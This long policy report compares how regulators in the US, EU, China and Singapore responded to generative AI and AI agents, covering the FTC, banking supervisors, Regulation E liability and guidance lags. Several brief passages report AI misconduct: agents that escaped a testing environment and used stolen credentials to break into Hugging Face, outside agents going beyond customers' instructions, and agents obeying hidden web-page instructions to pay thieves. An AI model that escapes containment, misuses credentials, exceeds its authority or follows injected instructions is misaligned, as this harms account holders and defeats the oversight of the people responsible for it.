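On 20 March 2023 FTC staff published a blog post on chatbots, deepfakes and voice clones. It told companies they could violate the FTC Act by making or selling a tool effectively designed to deceive, even if deception isn't its only purpose. In May staff published another post, on chatbots that steer people toward purchases they wouldn't otherwise make. Staff didn't need public comments to write either one, and both posts came out almost a year before a quarter of adults had used ChatGPT.

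The FTC announced five cases on 25 September 2024. Most concerned ordinary exaggeration in marketing. DoNotPay had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human one, and agreed to pay $193,000. Three other companies had sold online businesses that AI would supposedly make profitable. The FTC continued to bring such cases after the change of president. In April 2025 it announced a settlement with Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC said independent testing found the detector was right 53% of the time on general content.

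The fifth case was against Rytr, which sold a writing tool that could produce detailed customer reviews from a few words of input. Unlike in the other cases, the FTC treated supplying the tool as illegal in itself, a theory close to the one in the March 2023 post. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, he argued that an unfairness case needs proof of substantial, unavoidable injury, and that punishing the developer of a multipurpose tool for what others might do with it would discourage innovation. Ferguson became chairman in January 2025, and the FTC set aside the Rytr order that December. The FTC's position on false claims about AI has been stable since 2023, but its position on tools that other people can misuse changed after its leadership did.

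The FTC has been less hands-off about children. On 11 September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Snap and Character Technologies, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots, which talk to users as a friend or partner would. It used a power to demand information without alleging wrongdoing. It doesn't appear to have published its findings.

It has also extended the general ban to AI agents. According to Zweifel-Keegan, its position in October 2026 was that companies are responsible under consumer protection law for what their autonomous agents do.

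### Federal efforts to limit state AI laws

With the federal government issuing little on AI, states passed their own laws, which it then tried to limit. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the provision on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. On 11 December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over AI laws. He also asked for a proposed federal law that would override many of those laws but leave child safety laws in place.

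He also gave the FTC 90 days to explain when a state law that requires changes to truthful AI output conflicts with the federal ban on deception. The FTC released a proposed policy statement in early July 2026, almost four months late. In it, the FTC warned that companies that "alter or steer" their models' outputs to comply with laws like Colorado's risk deceiving consumers, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*.

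A developer that sells a model for ranking job applicants might adjust it so that fewer women are ranked at the bottom, to comply with a state ban on algorithmic discrimination. If it still advertises the ranking as the model's best prediction, it could mislead customers about what they are buying. PYMNTS's *FTC Proposal Puts AI Developers at Center of State-Federal Regulatory Conflict* (2026) stresses that the risk lies in making such changes without clear disclosure. A developer that explained the adjustment would presumably be much safer, in which case the conflict with state law is smaller than the warning suggests.

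The proposal's weak point is its use of the word "accuracy". It treats a model's output before the adjustment as accurate, but developers shape every model through their choice of data and training, and a ranking learned from biased past decisions may predict poorly. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) of the Electronic Frontier Foundation made a constitutional version of this objection, arguing that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. They urged the FTC to withdraw the proposal and go back to protecting consumers.

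Even a final statement would only be guidance. It could deter companies from following a state law, but a court would have to decide whether federal law overrides the state law. No final version seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

The table puts the four agencies' output together.

| Agency | What it issued | Date | Legal weight | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
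| FTC | Staff blog posts on chatbots and deepfakes | From March 2023 | Staff advice | Uncertain; the FTC has withdrawn much of its blog guidance from those years |
| FTC | Cases over false claims about AI | From September 2024 | Binds the companies involved | Continuing |
| FTC | Rytr order on a review-writing tool | September 2024 | Bound one company | Set aside December 2025 |
| FTC | Inquiry into companion chatbots | September 2025 | Companies must answer | No known findings |
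| FTC | Policy statement on AI accuracy | July 2026 | None yet | Proposal |
| CFPB | Report on bank chatbots | June 2023 | None | No guidance followed |
| CFPB | Circulars on explaining refusals by any algorithm | June 2022, April 2024 | Guidance | Withdrawn May 2025 |
| FDA | Advisory committee meetings | November 2024, November 2025 | Advice to the FDA | Discussion paper followed |
| FDA | Discussion paper | August 2026 | None | No draft guidance yet |
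| HUD | Guidance on housing ads and AI in general | April 2024 | Guidance | Withdrawn September 2025 |
| HUD | Guidance on tenant screening and AI in general | April 2024 | Guidance | Not on HUD's withdrawal list of April 2026 |

### What the states did

State legislatures have moved fastest on chatbots that act as therapists. In 2025, Utah required mental health chatbots to tell users that they are not human and restricted the sale of what users tell them. Illinois went further that August, banning companies from offering AI therapy while still letting licensed therapists use AI for paperwork. The ban took effect three months before the FDA's committee met to discuss therapy chatbots. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts.

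The Illinois and Utah laws are both reasonable responses to thin evidence, but regulators will learn different things from them. Illinois's ban protects people there from bad products, but it also prevents anyone there from finding out whether good ones work. Medicare's old limits on telehealth had the same side effect.

Utah has tried to avoid this problem with prescribing. A 2024 law lets the state's AI office relax particular rules for a company under a supervised agreement. In January 2026 the state announced that an AI from the company Doctronic could renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common drugs. A second pilot, which lets an AI from Nolla Health write new prescriptions for acne, began on 5 October 2026. Becker's Hospital Review described how supervision loosens in stages:

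1. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients.
2. Up to the 500th patient, a physician reviews each decision afterwards.
3. From then on, physicians check a weekly sample.

The AI can choose only from a short list of creams and other skin treatments, which is a sensible place to start because mistakes should be minor and easy to notice. But the first 500 patients would provide little evidence about rare, serious mistakes. If the AI harmed one patient in every 1,000, there would be about a 61% chance of seeing no case among those 500 (0.999^500 ≈ 0.61). Better evidence would require many more patients, and riskier drugs would require a longer first stage.

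Colorado's 2024 AI act, since repealed, would have required developers and users of AI to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in decisions on loans, housing, health care, jobs and other matters. It was broader than anything federal agencies had issued, and it would have been binding. The legislature set a start date of February 2026, then moved it to 30 June 2026 after businesses and the governor objected. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that Colorado had already repealed the act when the FTC singled it out in July.

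### China and the European Union

China's internet regulator published draft rules on generative AI on 11 April 2023, a little over four months after ChatGPT's release. It finished them on 10 July, and they took effect on 15 August. The rules apply to any company that offers generative AI to the public in mainland China. Providers must use lawful training data and respect "core socialist values". Those whose services could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms.

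China was able to move this quickly for two reasons. It had published rules on "deep synthesis" (AI-made text, images, voices and video) on 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT appeared, so officials had a recent text to build on. They also issued the new rules as "interim measures", which avoided the slower process of making a law. Officials still accommodated industry. The draft would have made providers guarantee that their training data was true and accurate, but the final text requires only effective measures to improve the data's quality, and it exempts research that companies don't release to the public.

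The China Internet Network Information Center counted 249 million users of generative AI at the end of 2024, about 18% of the population, and 515 million, or 36.5%, in June 2025. If mass adoption is dated to the June 2025 survey, China's binding rule came 23 months before it. As with telehealth, the lag is negative partly because of the regulator's own actions. ChatGPT has never been officially available in China, and Baidu, the search company, could open its chatbot to everyone only on 31 August 2023, after receiving approval.

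The European Commission proposed the AI Act, a binding law, in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and legislators had to add a chapter on general-purpose models during negotiations. The duties in that chapter have applied only since 2 August 2025, when generative AI was already in common use. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found that 33% of people aged 16 to 74 had used it in 2025.

The duties for high-risk uses, such as judging whether a person is creditworthy, were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone them, largely because the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply weren't ready. The 2026 amendments moved the start to December 2027, a delay of 16 months. For AI built into products such as medical devices, they moved the start by a year, to August 2028.

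European banks therefore know what the law will require of their lending models, but have until the end of 2027 to comply. American banks have had to give reasons for refusing loans since the 1970s, whatever technology they use, but have no current federal guidance on how to do this with a language model. It isn't clear whether loan applicants are better off in Europe or the US in the meantime.

### Case dates

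Where an agency has issued no guidance, the lag below runs to early December 2026 and is therefore a minimum. The housing lag depends most on which adoption date is used. If adoption among property managers passed a quarter in early 2024, the lag is already more than two and a half years.

| | Trade practices (FTC) | Consumer finance (CFPB) | Medicine (FDA) | Housing (HUD) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
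| First commercial use | No exact date; ChatGPT opened on 30 November 2022 | No exact date | No exact date | No exact date |
| Mass adoption | February 2024 (23% of adults have used ChatGPT) | End of 2025 (49% of banks, 59% of credit unions) | 2024 (inferred from physicians' use for notes and care plans) | Mid-2025 (stand-in: 45% of property managers use some kind of AI) |
| First guidance on generative AI | 20 March 2023 (staff blog post) | None; research report in June 2023 | None; discussion paper in August 2026 | None |
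| First binding rule | None | None | None | None |
| Withdrawal | Much of the blog guidance from those years; no exact date | Not applicable; related circulars withdrawn 12 May 2025 | Not applicable | Not applicable; related advertising guidance withdrawn 17 September 2025 |
| Guidance lag | About −11 months | At least 11 months | About two years so far | At least 17 months |
| Oversight gap | None at first; unclear since the withdrawals | Since the end of 2025 | Since 2024, for uses that count as medical devices | Since mid-2025 |

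## AI agents: the response of bank supervisors

The three federal bank supervisors rewrote their guidance on models in April 2026 but left out AI agents. The OCC published a framework on agents for its examiners on 4 November. By then, software from outside companies was logging in to customers' bank accounts, and several large banks had begun to block it.

### What changes when software acts

Suppose Janet Moore has $6,000 in her checking account. Her rent of $1,800 is due on Friday, and she wants to move whatever she doesn't need into a savings account at another bank. If she asks a chatbot, it can suggest moving $4,000, and she makes the transfer herself. If the chatbot doesn't account for the rent and suggests $5,000, she can catch the mistake before moving the money. An agent makes the transfer without asking her first. If it moves $5,000, the rent payment fails, and she may not find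 out until her landlord tells her.

Banks treat a correct login as evidence that the customer gave the instruction, but that doesn't help here because Janet approved a goal and never saw the amount. It is also harder to decide who made the mistake, because the developer could blame her vague request and she could blame the developer or the bank.

The bank's position depends heavily on whose agent it is.

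| | Chatbot that only advises | The bank's own agent | Outside agent with Janet's password |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who sends the instruction | Janet | The bank's software | Another company's software, logged in as Janet |
| What the bank can see | Janet's login and transfer | Her request and a log of what the agent did | A normal login, unless the bank detects the software |
| What limits the agent | It can't move money | Limits that the bank builds in | Only what Janet's password allows |

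If Janet gives an AI agent her bank password, it can usually do far more than she intended. It could pay strangers, read years of statements or change her address. A safer method is for the bank to give the agent its own credential, which might allow only transfers between Janet's accounts, up to $4,000 a month, until she cancels it. But the bank and the agent's developer first have to agree on how to connect.

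### How many banks and customers use agents

There seems to be no published count of how many American banks or bank customers use agents. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, cites a 2026 Deloitte report in which nearly three-quarters of companies planned to deploy autonomous agents within two years, but only 21% had a mature system for governing them. These figures cover companies in general, and the first measures plans rather than use.

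Cornerstone Advisors found that 49% of banks had deployed generative AI by about the end of 2025, which is the nearest figure for their adoption of agents. Most current agents run on generative models, so the end of 2025 can serve as an approximate date for mass adoption of agents. It is probably too early, because a bank can use generative AI to summarize documents for years before letting it move money.

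No comparable figure exists for customers. Half of American adults use chatbots, but asking a chatbot about savings accounts is different from giving it a password. The reports of October 2026 showed that some customers had shared their passwords with chatbots, but not how many.

### From the April exclusion to the attorneys general's letter

The OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC excluded generative and agentic AI from their model guidance of 17 April 2026 because these technologies were "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks could previously try to apply the 2011 guidance to a language model, but the exclusion left them with no federal model guidance for these systems.

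The agencies promised to issue a request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including agents. According to the law firm Orrick (2026), the OCC still described the request as a plan in a mid-May risk report and said the answers might inform future supervisory expectations. The agencies do not appear to have issued the request by early December, more than seven months after the promise.

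Banks had to explain their AI controls to supervisors who had not yet published any view on what good controls were. *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026), citing Reuters, reported on 12 June that regulators had started asking about AI in routine examinations. *Bank regulators ramp up AI scrutiny in lending and underwriting* (Sexton, 2026) named the OCC and the Federal Reserve, and reported lawyers' advice that mortgage brokers should expect similar questions.

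State supervisors published first. Their umbrella group released questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 16 September 2026). State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, although the largest banks have national charters and answer to the OCC.

A week later, 26 state attorneys general from both parties asked Congress to regulate AI immediately, warning of a possible threat to the financial system, infrastructure and national security. Their main example, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework* (2026), was a July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The attorneys general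 asked for federal oversight of safety testing, government-led investigations of incidents with public findings, and for states to keep their powers.

Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, contrasted the attorneys general's letter with the federal banking agencies' decision to exclude agentic AI from their guidance. The two did differ in attitude, but the letter was mostly about AI developers. Even if Congress had done everything the attorneys general asked, a bank would still not have known how to supervise an agent that moves a customer's money.

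### Banks block outside agents

By October the supervisors' questions had become more specific. Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026), in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, reported that three top US regulators, including the Federal Reserve, were questioning banks about advanced AI. The regulators asked whether banks used Chinese technology, whether they used agents in cyber defense, and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. The reporters also said the Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. The article is based on unnamed sources, so it is better evidence of regulators' concerns than of their requirements.

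Banks were also dealing with agents they hadn't chosen. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios on 22 October that unvetted AI agents were getting into customers' accounts. Banks including Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo were trying to contain the risk. Some agents seemed to have gone beyond customers' instructions, though Reuters could not immediately verify those cases (EconoTimes, *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money*, 2026).

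JPMorgan blocked some of the services that let customers share their login details with agents. *US banks block AI agents amid fears of unauthorized access* (Sunil, 2026) reports that the banks said they were worried about unauthorized transactions and financial losses. *Major US Banks Move to Block AI Agents Over Account Access Concerns* (Abdullahi, 2026) adds open questions about permissions and financial data. *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers* (Beliūnas, 2026) dates the first blocks to about a week before the Axios article and reports that some of the same banks were helping to design official access for Meta's agents.

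Banks have a valid security reason to keep AI agents out, because they can't easily tell an agent acting for a customer from a thief with the same password. They also have a commercial reason, since an agent told to find the best interest rate would move deposits out of accounts that pay almost nothing. Without a published position from a regulator on which agents a bank must admit, each bank decides for itself.

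### The OCC's framework

On 4 November the OCC issued Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026), to help its examiners evaluate how banks use AI in ordinary business, from credit decisions to payments and customer service. It supplements existing guidance on areas such as technology and compliance, and applies mainly to the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance left out. Under the bulletin, examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk.

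The framework has sixteen components in six groups, which the OCC calls pillars. Two components each appear in two groups. The examples in the last column are invented and assume that Janet uses her bank's own agent.

| Pillar | Components | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | Defined purpose and permitted use | The agent may move money between Janet's accounts but not add a new payee |
| Risk | Risk classification and criticality assessment | The bank works out how much she could lose and whether it could get the money back |
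| Control | Human controls; model risk management; data governance; privacy; compliance; cybersecurity | A person approves transfers above a limit, and the agent can't read other customers' records |
| Oversight | Governance and accountability; human controls; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency | A named executive is responsible for the agent and sees its error rate |
| Resilience | Operational resilience; cybersecurity | Staff can switch the agent off and still process transfers |
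| Assurance | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge | Logs show why the agent moved $5,000 instead of $4,000 |

The human controls involve either a person who approves each action before it happens (a human "in the loop") or a person who watches the system and can step in (a human "on the loop"). According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may choose between them based on factors such as the possible consequences, whether the action is reversible, and volume.

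The volume of transactions often determines whether people can approve each one. If a bank's agent makes 200,000 transfers a day and a person spends one minute approving each, the bank needs more than 400 people working eight-hour days. If software flags only the most unusual 0.5% for review, two or three people can handle them. But if the agent gets one transfer in 10,000 wrong, or 20 a day, and the flags catch 80% of those, four wrong transfers a day still go through. Because an average accuracy of 99.99% would look excellent in a report to the board despite these errors, the framework covers rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance.

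The framework also covers agents like the ones JPMorgan blocked. Examiners at Morgan Stanley or JPMorgan can ask how the bank would detect, contain and recover from problems with outside agents that use its channels, but the framework gives no guidance on whether the bank should let those agents in.

### How the framework ranks risk

The OCC suggests classifying each use by its potential consequences, the transfer of agency (how much the bank lets the software decide and do), and the degree of human oversight, more than by technical sophistication. In its example, a simple agent that follows fixed rules but can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents.

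Janet's bank could use the same language model in three ways:

- The model suggests a transfer, and Janet approves it. A mistake costs her nothing if she spots it.
- The agent moves up to $500 at a time between her own accounts, and staff monitor it. Mistakes are small, and the bank can usually reverse them.
- The agent can pay anyone, immediately and without review. One mistake could empty the account, and the recipient may be gone by the time anyone notices.

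The framework includes an illustrative method for sorting uses into risk tiers, and the last use would rank highest by these criteria. This kind of classification should age fairly well because it doesn't depend on the current state of the technology. The FDA's guidance on phone apps, which also focused on the harm a mistake could do, has lasted since 2013.

Human oversight is the less durable criterion. The FDA found a similar test hard to apply to medical software, and supervisors will probably have the same trouble applying theirs to bank staff who watch thousands of transfers. The OCC's definition of monitoring partly addresses this by requiring that the person have the practical ability to intervene as well as the authority.

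### Why the OCC calls it "super intelligence"

The OCC uses "super intelligence", or SI, for the technologies that federal law defines as artificial intelligence, together with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". This definition includes ordinary fraud filters, whereas AI researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that far exceeds people at almost everything. The OCC took the term from Executive Order 14434, which President Trump issued in September 2026 and the Federal Register published on 2 October.

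The name doesn't change what examiners look at, but it is likely to cause confusion. Bank policies, contracts and earlier guidance refer to AI, so a compliance officer who searches for that term could miss the framework. Independent Banker's *AI risk management guides for community banks* reports that a group the Treasury formed with industry had already written a lexicon so that bank managers and examiners would use AI terms consistently. The OCC's framework has its own lexicon in an appendix.

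The order also commits agencies to the technology's adoption. Citing the order, the OCC wrote that it supports reasonable adoption and wants to set an example for the banks it supervises. The OCC used AI to help prepare the framework, and a person reviewed, edited and approved the text.

### Whether the framework counts as guidance

The OCC said explicitly that the framework sets no expectations for banks. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), banks are not expected to use it to assess their AI or how they manage its risks. Nearly every suggestion uses "may" or "could". Even the point that controls should be stricter where failure would do more harm is worded as "control intensity could increase".

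A document counts as guidance here if it states what examiners will look for. The framework only just meets this test, because examiners may use it but don't have to. No supervisory guidance has legal force, so the framework's lack of it doesn't disqualify it. The OCC's regulation, reproduced on the legal site CustomsMobile, lets examiners cite guidance only as an example of safe practice.

The best argument against counting the 2026 framework as guidance is that a bank can't use it to find out whether its controls are adequate. It lists subjects for examiners to think about, whereas the 1997 bulletin on credit scoring listed faults that examiners had found and wanted banks to fix. Still, banks can use the list to prepare for examinations, and compliance departments are unlikely to ignore it even though the OCC said they could.

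On balance, the framework counts as guidance, which gives a lag of about ten months from the end of 2025. If it doesn't count, the lag is at least 11 months and still growing. Only the OCC issued the framework, so state banks supervised by the Federal Reserve or the FDIC have no federal equivalent. The longer figure applies to them either way. The 2011 guidance caused a similar split between charters.

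The effect of the framework also depends on whether examiners can act on what they find. Regulators have recently made it harder for examiners to issue and escalate criticism of banks. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to drop those policies because they could obstruct oversight of AI risks. Even if the framework helps examiners ask better questions, it may not change much if they have less power to insist on answers.

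### Would guidance on agents be obsolete on arrival?

The agencies left agents out in April because they thought the technology was changing too fast. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, took this as a signal that definitive guidance is impractical, but argued that banks still have to face the risks. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, thought examiners already had some of the tools they needed, in which case the delay did little harm.

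The FTC's 2000 guidance on online ads partly supports the fear that guidance becomes outdated, since phones made its advice about screens outdated, but not its advice about putting fees next to prices. Bank supervisors would run much less of this risk if they wrote about consequences, permissions and records rather than particular models.

The American Banker article makes the opposite case. It accepts that the 2011 guidance suited language models badly and was slowing their use, but objects that the agencies removed it without a replacement, while examiners would still ask each bank how it tests and monitors its agents. The 2011 approach also relied on each model having one owner and an independent validator, whereas agents often work in chains, with one agent's output becoming the next one's input. If five agents in a row each get 99% of cases right, about 5% of cases contain at least one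 error.

According to a more alarming figure in the article, from the company Galileo AI, one compromised agent corrupted 87% of later decisions within four hours. But Galileo sells tools for monitoring AI, and a bank's agents may be much better isolated from each other. The article's point about insurance is more solid, because since 1 January 2026 insurers have been able to use standard clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. Vendors' contracts also commonly cap their liability at 12 months of fees, so a bank whose agent makes an expensive mistake may have to absorb most of the cost.

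The November framework weakens the case for issuing no guidance on agents. It is general, and the OCC called it a "living document" and promised regular updates. It came less than seven months after the agencies had excluded agents as too novel. The April decision was defensible as a pause while staff worked on a replacement, but the agencies gave no date for one. Customers still don't know who pays for a mistake, because the framework doesn't settle that question.

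### Who pays when an agent makes a mistake

No American regulator appears to have issued payment-error rules specific to agents. The general rules are in Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and is now administered by the CFPB. It protects consumers against "unauthorized" transfers, meaning those that someone else starts without actual authority and that don't benefit the consumer.

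Under an exception to the definition, if a customer gives someone her card or password, that person's transfers generally count as authorized until she tells the bank otherwise, even if the person exceeds her instructions. The exception was written with relatives and colleagues in mind, but it seems to cover a company that runs an agent too. Beliūnas describes the result as a transfer of liability to customers who share a password.

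| What happens | Who probably bears the loss |
| --- | --- |
| A thief steals Janet's password and takes $4,000 | The bank, except for up to $50 if she reports the theft within two business days of learning of it |
| The bank's own agent sends $4,000 to the wrong account | The bank, if the transfer counts as an error under Regulation E |
| An outside agent with her password sends $4,000 to the wrong account | Janet, unless she had already told the bank that the agent was no longer authorized |
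| An outside agent reads a web page with hidden instructions and pays a thief | Unclear |

The last case is the hardest. Agents can mistake text on a web page for an instruction from their user, and criminals exploit this. CFPB staff wrote in 2021 that a transfer is still unauthorized if a thief tricks a customer into giving up her password. Janet could argue that the same should apply when a thief tricks her agent. The bank could reply that she gave the agent her password willingly and that the agent made the payment. Both arguments are reasonable, and a paragraph of guidance could settle the question.

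Regulation E would not help much with Janet's original problem either. When the agent moved $5,000 into her own savings account, she kept the money, so the transfer probably wasn't unauthorized. She would have to claim her loss, the landlord's late fee, from the agent's developer, whose terms of service may well exclude it.

### Singapore's approach

Singapore addressed agents in finance earlier. On 13 November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the central bank and financial regulator, proposed guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions that explicitly covered generative AI and AI agents. Institutions would keep an inventory of their AI, assess how much each use matters, and apply controls throughout its life. They would have 12 months to adapt after the final version. On 22 January 2026 the government's media and technology agency added a voluntary framework on agents for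 companies in any industry. It recommends limiting an agent's powers in advance, keeping people accountable, applying technical controls and making users aware of their own responsibilities.

Singapore's proposal for financial institutions came five months before the American agencies excluded agents and almost a year before the OCC's framework. The two regulators want banks to consider similar things, but they differ on complexity. Singapore's criteria are a system's impact, its complexity and how far the institution relies on it, while the OCC plays down technical sophistication. The OCC's approach makes more sense for a simple agent with access to payments, but Singapore's would give more weight to a system that nobody can explain.

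The bigger difference is that the Monetary Authority of Singapore can consider how well an institution follows its guidelines when assessing the institution's risk, even though the guidelines aren't law. The OCC has ruled out doing this with its guidance. Singapore also has one financial regulator, so it didn't need three agencies to agree.

### Case dates

| | AI agents in national banks (OCC) | Customers' own agents (CFPB) |
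| --- | --- | --- |
| First commercial use | No exact date | No exact date |
| Mass adoption | End of 2025 (stand-in: 49% of banks have deployed generative AI) | No usage figure; reports of agents in accounts from October 2026 |
| First guidance | 4 November 2026 (examiner framework) | None |
| First binding rule | None on agents | None on agents; Regulation E applies |
| Withdrawal | None; the 2011 guidance on all models ended on 17 April 2026 | Not applicable |
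| Guidance lag | About ten months; at least 11 months if the framework doesn't count | Unknown |
| Time in force | One month so far | Not applicable |
| Oversight gap | End of 2025 to November 2026, with general model guidance in force until April | Unknown without a date for mass adoption |

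## What made regulators fast or slow across the cases

The OCC published its framework on AI agents about ten months after the approximate date they reached mass adoption, but took about 17 years to publish guidance on consumer credit scoring. The table below lists every case by guidance lag, longest first. An asterisk marks a stand-in date for mass adoption. The table includes online advertising only once, leaving out the FTC's later guidance on search ads, social media posts and phones, so that one agency doesn't dominate the list.

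| Case | First commercial use | Mass adoption | First guidance | First binding rule | Withdrawn or replaced | Guidance lag | Time in force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Credit scoring, consumer loans (OCC) | By 1958 | End of 1970s* | May 1997 | March 1977 | April 2026 | 17 years | Nearly 29 years |
| Targeted housing ads (HUD) | November 2007 | October 2016* | April 2024 | None | September 2025 | 7½ years | 17 months |
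| Tenant screening (HUD) | No date | August 2017 or earlier* | April 2024 | None | None listed | At least 6½ years | At least 23 months |
| Machine-learning devices (FDA) | 1995 | 2018* | December 2024 | None | August 2025 | 6 years | 8½ months |
| Medical phone apps (FDA) | 2008 | May 2011* | September 2013 | None | None | 28 months | Over 13 years |
| Credit scoring, small-business loans (OCC) | Before 1995 | 1995–97 | May 1997 | March 1977 | April 2026 | 0 to 2½ years | Nearly 29 years |
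| Online advertising (FTC) | October 1994 | December 1998 | May 2000 | None in general | March 2013 | 17 months | Nearly 13 years |
| AI agents in national banks (OCC) | No date | End of 2025* | November 2026 | None | None | 10 months | 1 month so far |
| Generative AI, trade practices (FTC) | November 2022 | February 2024 | March 2023 | None | Partly; no date | −11 months | Uncertain |
| Children's data online (FTC) | Mid-1990s | December 1998* | July 1997 | November 1999 | None | −17 months | Over 26 years (the rule) |
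| Telehealth licensing (state boards) | No date | 2020* | April 2014 | Older state laws | 2022 | −6 years | 8 years |
| Telehealth prescribing (DEA) | No date | 2020* | April 2001 | April 2009 | None | −19 years | Nearly 7 years (pandemic rules) |
| Telehealth payment (Medicare) | No date | 2020 | January 1999 | Late 1998 | Waived March 2020 | −21 years | Over 18 years (location limits) |
| Generative AI, medicine (FDA) | No date | 2024 | None | None | – | About 2 years so far | – |
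| Generative AI, housing (HUD) | No date | Mid-2025* | None | None | – | At least 17 months | – |
| Generative AI, consumer finance (CFPB) | No date | End of 2025 | None | None | – | At least 11 months | – |
| Automated home valuations (bank supervisors) | Before December 2010 | No figure | December 2010 | August 2024 | None | Unknown | At least 13 years |
| Customers' own AI agents (CFPB) | No date | No figure | None | None | – | Unknown | – |

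Thirteen cases have both a date for mass adoption and some guidance. Their lags range from −21 years to 17 years, with a median of 10 to 17 months. (The median is itself a range because the date for small-business scoring is uncertain.)

That median is probably too low. The three telehealth lags are negative largely because Medicare and the DEA held down use, and the count leaves out three AI cases in which the agency still hasn't issued guidance. The median changes a lot with the choice of cases:

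| Cases counted | Number | Median lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All with guidance | 13 | 10–17 months |
| With guidance, excluding telehealth | 10 | 22–28 months |
| All with guidance, plus the three still waiting | 16 | 14–28 months |
| The same, excluding telehealth | 13 | 17 months to 6 years |

The range in the last row is wide because three cases are still awaiting guidance and nobody knows when it will come. The median would be 17 months if all three agencies published guidance tomorrow, and six years if each took more than six years.

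### How the ranking depends on the clock

Six cases have a usable date for first sale, counting ChatGPT's release as the first sale of generative AI.

| Case | Mass adoption to guidance | First sale to guidance | Mass adoption to binding rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Credit scoring, consumer loans | 17 years | 39 years | −3 years |
| Targeted housing ads | 7½ years | 16½ years | Over 10 years; none yet |
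| Machine-learning devices | 6 years | About 30 years | About 8 years; none yet |
| Medical phone apps | 28 months | About 5 years | Over 15 years; none yet |
| Online advertising | 17 months | 5½ years | 28 years; none yet on disclosures in general |
| Generative AI (FTC) | −11 months | Under 4 months | Nearly 3 years; none yet |

Measuring delays from a technology's first sale makes them longer but hardly changes the order of the cases. The order almost reverses if the delay ends only when a regulator issues a binding rule. Consumer credit scoring then goes from slowest to fastest, and online advertising becomes the slowest, although the FTC was suing online advertisers before the first banner ad. An agency that relies on general law and guidance will always look slow if only binding rules count.

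### Emergencies

The SEC's trading halts, which are outside the set, were faster than any normal case in it. The commission approved them on 10 June 2010, five weeks after the flash crash, at first only for shares in the S&P 500 index. According to the SEC (2010), the stock exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, had proposed the rules. Mary Schapiro, the SEC's chairman, had called them to a meeting after the crash. In September the SEC extended the halts to the Russell 1000 index and some exchange-traded funds. The halts began as a six-month pilot due to end on 10 December, but the pilot was still running almost two years after it began. ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Approves Rules Related to ‘Flash Crash’* (2012) reports that the commission approved a replacement, which blocks trades outside a price band, at the end of May 2012.

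Medicare's telehealth waivers of March 2020 fit the same pattern. They came within seven weeks of the public health emergency declaration and are still temporary. The 2008 financial crisis led Congress to order a rule on home valuations, but the agencies took 14 years to write it. The difference is probably how much the agencies had to work out for themselves. The SEC approved a text that the industry had drafted, and Medicare suspended limits that already existed. Six agencies had to write the home valuation rule from scratch and agree on it.

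Emergency powers aren't enough to make regulators fast either. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplaces, can issue emergency standards, but GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) found that it had not issued one since 1983 because the legally required evidence was too hard to compile.

### Deadlines

HUD met its 180-day deadline for housing guidance, and the FTC published its children's privacy rule 13 days after its one-year deadline. The DEA, which also had one year, published its special registration rule seven years late. The FTC was almost four months late with a proposed policy statement on AI that was due in 90 days.

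The consequences of missing a deadline seem to matter more than the deadline itself. The Federal Reserve Board had to finish Regulation B before the new credit protections started in March 1977, whereas the DEA's missed deadline left the ban on remote prescribing in place. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* supports this reading. Agencies miss statutory deadlines much more often than they meet them, and a deadline speeds up a rule by only a few months on average. Laws with an automatic penalty for lateness work better. A 1984 law, for example, would have banned certain waste disposal methods if the regulations on them were late.

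Faster rules come at the expense of other work. Gersen's *Deadlines in administrative law* points out that a deadline moves staff and money away from work without one. One study of automatic penalties found that the agency had neglected other duties and left too little time for some scientific questions.

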